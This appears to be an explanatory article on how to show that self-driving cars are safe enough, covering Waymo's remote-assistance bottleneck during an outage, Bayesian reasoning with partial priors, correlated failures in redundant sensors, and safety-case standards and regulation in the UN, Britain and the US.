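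Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself. That leaves at most 63 cars for people to retrieve, which matches the SFCTA's count of at least 63.

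The harm was greater than the small number of retrievals suggests. According to the SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. In its filing, Waymo said it could not speculate about the first responders' experience, but it later apologised at a public hearing.

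Koopman's first condition was largely met that evening, since the cars recognised that they might need help and asked for it. The third was not met, because the assistants didn't have time to answer. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Suppose each of a fleet's 3,000 cars needs half a minute of a remote assistant's time once an hour. On average, 25 assistants are busy, and if the requests are independent, that number typically varies by only about five, so 70 assistants are more than enough. Now suppose 829 of the cars reach a dark traffic signal after every three minutes of driving and need half a minute of help each time. Answering them promptly would take about 118 assistants, in addition to about 18 for the rest of the fleet. With only 70 on duty, each of the 829 cars would wait four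 to five minutes at every dark signal.

The actual delays may also have had other causes. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so the order in which assistants free them matters. Waymo's assistants could do little about the blocking directly, because they advise the cars but do not drive them.

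Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. This shortens the queue but also removes a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars judge these intersections well enough alone. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Koopman wants operators to plan for earthquakes and hurricanes before they experience one.

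Later events suggest that fixing the response to dark signals was not enough. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo prepared better for a storm that November. It reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 am, but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Reducing the fleet in advance requires a forecast, so it would not help with a sudden event such as a substation fire.

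### How often the cars ask

Markey asked seven American operators how often their vehicles request help and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does. All seven refused to give a rate. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, May Mobility said that such figures could be misleading because companies measure them differently, and Tesla's reply did not address the question.

In its letter to Markey, Waymo called the data on its cars' requests for assistance a trade secret. It said that requests per mile have fallen considerably, and that the cars resolve the vast majority before an assistant answers. It also said that cars may send requests even when they can confidently proceed. A high request rate would therefore not necessarily mean that the cars often get stuck, but the letter gives no figures that outsiders could use to check Waymo's claims.

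Waymo's published staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on how often its vehicles request help. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drives. If each answer took half a minute and the assistants were never idle, they could answer one request every three miles, but the true rate could be a hundred times lower.

Operators disclose more about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote assistant. Among companies that gave figures, average one-way latency ranges from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, which is short compared with the seconds or minutes a person may need to understand the scene. Even a complete count of requests would leave out situations in which a car needed help but did not send a request. Operators have to search recordings of drives without requests to find those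 situations.

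## Adding knowledge of the design, and what safety standards accept

Developers know a lot about a car before it drives on public roads, such as which parts they have verified and how the car responds when a sensor fails. The zero-failure bound doesn't use this knowledge, which is one reason it takes 275 million miles without a death to show that a car matches human drivers. An assessor who counts the design as evidence can ask for fewer miles, but must then say how much weight that evidence gets.

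### A partial prior and its worst case

A Bayesian assessor could express knowledge of the design as a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the test begins. Hardly anyone can justify that much detail. When a test produces few failures or none, the unjustified details can determine the result, as they did for Littlewood and Strigini's observer who gave every rate equal weight.

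Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. The assessor states a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some figure, and uses the least favourable complete prior consistent with that belief. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question about deaths.

In their example, engineers aim for a death rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, one hundredth of the human rate. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the engineers have succeeded. The assessor needs to establish only the much weaker claim that the death rate is no higher than the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

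The partial prior leaves open where the other 10% lies. If it lay at one death per million miles, a few million clean miles would practically rule it out. The least favourable place is just above p, because such a car fails the claim but has a better chance of a clean record than any more dangerous car. For the 90%, the least favourable place is ε itself, since a clean record is slightly less likely there than at lower rates. After n miles without a death, the probability that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

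0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

After 69 million miles, a car with rate ε has a 99.2% chance of a clean record, and a car just above the human rate has a 47% chance. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.893 and 0.047, and 0.893 is 95% of their sum. The assessor can therefore claim 95% confidence after a quarter of RAND's distance.

Zhao and colleagues also give the result for an assessor who is only 10% confident beforehand. The other rows below follow from the same formula.

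| Confidence before testing that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Most of the final confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no road test, and one who starts at 90% needs the test only to halve the remaining doubt. A car as deadly as human drivers would pass that test nearly half the time. Clean driving also can't support any claim stricter than the engineers' goal, because the partial prior allows all 90% of the probability to lie exactly at ε.

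A single death greatly changes the result. In the example, the assessor assumes that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or engine can always fail. After a death, the least favourable prior moves the 90% down to that floor. A death would be almost impossible for so safe a car, so the accident is strong evidence that the car is one of the dangerous ones. By the same formula, showing that the car matches human drivers would then take about 1.6 billion miles, or about 500 million if the floor were ε. The floor is only a rough guess, and it had no effect on the result before the death.

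### What would justify 90%

Zhao and colleagues suggest several grounds for the prior. The car may have a safety subsystem that brings it to a stop and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The assessor can also check what share of similar past systems judged free of safety faults really were. Failure-free simulation can add confidence if the simulator is trustworthy.

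Driverless cars have very little history of this kind. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, an assessor with no prior opinion must see eight successes in eight attempts before giving the next attempt a 90% chance of success. Here, a success is a car model with a hundredth of the death rate of human drivers, and confirming that rate for just one earlier model would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

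The argument therefore has to rely mainly on the verified subsystem. An emergency brake that reacts to any solid object might prevent many collisions, however the learned software classifies the object. But at roadworks where two directions of traffic share one lane, a car that ignores the worker's stop sign may meet an oncoming truck, which could hit the car even after the emergency brake has stopped it.

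Software updates create another problem for the prior. Suppose the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the developers release a second. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs about 19 million miles of its own if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. At about 15 million miles a month, Waymo's fleet would take five or six weeks to drive 19 million miles and eleven months to drive 170 million.

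The second version could need more driving than the first because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that the first version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the second is no worse than the first. An assessor with equally good direct grounds for the second version could start again and ask for 69 million miles.

It's doubtful that anyone could justify 99% for a retrained network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that carrying evidence over from earlier versions of learned components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough how the models work. Salako and Muhammad list newer methods that make more use of the earlier record, including one for staged deployment, but these also start from beliefs about how the versions compare or how likely the software is to be free of faults.

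### Two channels and the failures they share

Redundancy is another feature of the design that an assessor might count. Suppose a car has two perception channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, and each fails to detect an obstacle once in 10⁴ encounters. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses one only when both channels fail. With independent failures, that happens with probability

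10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses this reasoning to argue for validating the two channels separately. By the zero-failure bound, each channel needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss, compared with 300 million for the pair tested together. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which Mobileye's researchers wrote, requires only that the channels be approximately independent. The physical argument for this independence is that low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, while the metal objects that cause radar errors need not affect a camera.

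If 1% of each channel's failures are shared, the probability that both fail together is about 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times higher than if their failures were independent. Engineers call a failure of both channels from a single source a common-cause failure. The source may be a faulty power supply, an outdated map or the training data. For example, if one team labelled the data for both channels and had no category for electric scooters, both channels may misclassify them.

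In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by having 27 people at two universities write programs from the same specification, then running each program on a million inputs. Twenty-three of the programs failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as if the failures had been independent.

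Failures can coincide even when the programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller described this mathematically in 1989, building on earlier work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that the two channels fail in situation x. Averaged over real use, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = mean of a × mean of b + covariance of a and b

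The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both channels. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, and each channel misses the obstacle in 1% of those and in none of the others. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 encounters. Even if their failures are independent within the hard encounters, both channels fail together in one encounter in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

The same formula partly supports Mobileye. If the camera has trouble only in low sun and the lidar only in heavy spray, the covariance can be negative and the pair can do better than independence would predict. This is why Littlewood and Miller recommended deliberately different methods of development. Two sensors differ more than two programs written from one specification, so Knight and Leveson's result does not directly apply to them. But both sensors can still fail together, because low sun and spray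 can occur at the same time, and a pedestrian almost hidden behind a van is hard for every sensor to detect.

For neural networks, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* found correlated errors even when the networks had separate training data and different architectures. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. Recognising digits is very different from driving, so the size of the effect may be quite different on the road.

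Developers could try to measure how often the two channels fail together. To support a joint rate of 10⁻⁸, they would have to show that the second channel fails in at most one of every 10⁴ cases where the first fails. By the zero-failure bound, that takes 30,000 failures of the first channel with none shared by the second. Since the first channel fails once in 10⁴ encounters, collecting those failures takes 300 million encounters, as many as testing the pair together. Separate validation therefore saves testing only to the extent that developers assume independence without measuring it. Butler and Finelli made much the same objection to redundant flight software in 1993.

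Redundancy can still make a car much safer. Even if the two channels share 1% of their failures, the pair misses about a hundredth as many obstacles as one channel would. The pair also causes more false alarms, because the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, including one that isn't there. A second sensor gives no protection if both channels report the same wrong interpretation, as they might with the worker's sign.

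### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Standards bodies do not require developers to test every possible situation. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as intended, such as when a working camera network misreads an unusual sign. It complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. Kelly Smith explains in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* that ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

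| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A fixed sign with a hand on the post, which the car handles in tests | A hand-held sign, after developers discover that the car misreads it |
| Unknown | A pedestrian with a disco ball, whom nobody has considered but the car would avoid | A hand-held sign, before anyone has thought of testing it |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. When they discover the trouble with hand-held signs, the scenario moves from unknown to known, and a successful repair makes it non-hazardous. Since they can't empty the unknown hazardous group, or even know how large it is, the standard requires them to argue that the residual risk is acceptable. They choose an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and plan enough testing to support the claim that the car meets it.

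That argument again depends on the rate claim, so the developer still needs exposure that resembles real use, and the same limits apply to how low a rate that exposure can support.

### Kodiak's attempt to quantify the unknown

Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, says it can measure known and unknown risk with two tools. Smith, who describes them for the company, calls the first a probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers also use in aerospace and nuclear power. It divides driving into types of scenario and, for each type, combines estimates of how often the truck encounters it, how likely a collision then is, and how severe the collision would be.

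Suppose, using invented numbers, that a truck meets a stalled vehicle once every 10,000 miles, hits one in 100,000 of them, and kills someone in one of every 20 collisions. Stalled vehicles then cause one death per 20 billion miles. The engineers add up the rates for all kinds of hazard to get a total, and can see which kinds contribute most. They also record how uncertain each estimate is, and Smith says missing evidence counts against the truck.

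The second tool, BreakPoint, looks for kinds that are not yet in the calculation. In simulation, it adds realistic errors to the signals that pass through the driving software and searches for those that lead to a collision. In one case, it found that the perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Smith estimates that the trucks would have had to drive tens of thousands of miles to encounter this situation once, whereas BreakPoint found it in minutes.

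This is good evidence that the tool finds faults early, but weaker evidence about how much risk remains. A situation that arises every few tens of thousands of miles is common compared with those that matter for a target of one death in 100 million miles. BreakPoint also searches for failures instead of sampling real operation, so the failures it finds aren't the random sample that a Good-Turing estimate needs. A search that stops finding new failures may have found all the failures it can produce, while others remain.

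As with a perception contract, the total risk also depends on how often the assumptions fail, in this case how often the truck meets a situation outside the calculation. Careful estimates for the listed scenarios do not determine that probability. Sifakis also doubts that developers have sound criteria for choosing scenarios. Smith's article gives no risk figures, so outsiders can't check how large an allowance Kodiak makes for unknown situations. The company acknowledges that demonstrating a very low rate of severe collisions through brute-force testing would take an infeasible number of tests.

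### Safety cases and learned components

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. It organises all this evidence in a safety case, in which the developer states a claim, such as "the car obeys hand-held stop signs within its ODD", explains why it should be true, and supplies the evidence. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is coherent and whether the developer has considered a long list of possible hazards. The standard sets no required mileage or maximum crash rate, so developers must choose their own measures and defend them.

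UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal a false claim while the car is in service. For hand-held signs, the indicator might be how often a car passes one without permission. Suppose the safety case claims at most one violation in 10,000 encounters, and reviewers find five in the first 10,000. If the claim were true, the probability of five or more violations would be about 0.4%, so the developers would have to investigate even if nobody was hurt.

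Such an indicator can reveal an error in the argument long before deaths do, but only if somebody detects the violations. If the car's own software identifies which signs were hand-held, it will leave out the ones it misread, so reviewers need an independent source, such as recorded video or reports from road crews.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the same approach to learned components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component from its role in the car, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and plan how to monitor the component after release. For a pedestrian detector, they have to explain why the data contain enough people in rain gear, and how they would find out if the data didn't. The specification makes such gaps easier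 to notice, but it does not supply the missing rule for recognising a pedestrian.

### The UN rules

The rules for driverless vehicles that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 follow the safety-case approach. They have two versions, one for each of two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept vehicles approved in each other's countries. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones) belongs to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China take part only in the 1998 agreement, according to an AFP report on CTV News.

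Under the draft, a manufacturer must show before release that it manages safety throughout the vehicle's life, and auditors check this. It must also show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible evidence, and submit a safety case. After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report serious events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, notes that it sets general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative performance requirements.

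Authorities therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a document meant to help them was still a draft in mid-2026, and the working group expected a revised version in September. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether it treats unknown scenarios adequately. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology. In December 2026 the rules had not yet taken effect, but they were expected to in January 2027.

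### Britain's behavioural test

Britain plans to use the UN rules for technical approval and add its own authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The minister will have to consider a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, proposes that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

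The government wants to judge this mainly by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the road. Examiners already assess human drivers this way, and members of the public at government workshops also described good driving in terms of behaviour, not statistics. A behavioural test can identify a car that rolls through stop signs, even if it has never crashed.

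The government then infers that if a vehicle shows careful and competent behaviour, such vehicles will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This inference is weaker for a machine than for a person. An examiner who sees a learner handle 30 junctions can assume some common sense about the next one, but a car that handles the same 30 may still misread a worker's sign. The Act partly compensates for this after release by also requiring the minister to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year.

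The consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) says the final statement will go to Parliament in 2027 if the consultation supports it. Until then, Britain has no settled list of what a developer must show to meet its legal standard for driverless cars.

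### American federal policy

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and do not need government approval before selling them. Sidley notes that no federal regulation specifically covers automated driving, and thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. The vote in Geneva therefore did not require manufacturers to file a safety case in the United States. In January 2026, NHTSA had asked for public comments on the draft, including on how it might affect future domestic action (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

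The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a hearing on the draft bill that manufacturers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive. If regulators see a safety case only when they request it, they may not request it until after a crash.

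A House panel advanced that bill in February. In May another House committee approved a transport bill that would create the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles such as trucks. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June that it remained to be seen whether Congress would agree on wider legislation. The administration was also working on rules for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Late in the year, the trucking publication Land Line still described a patchwork of state laws without clear national safety rules, in *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*

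Federal regulators therefore depend heavily on what happens after release. NHTSA (2026) has applied to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years, with changes that it says will reduce the burden on companies and focus reporting on safety-critical information. Crash reports can reveal situations that a developer missed, but only after a car has encountered them on the road.
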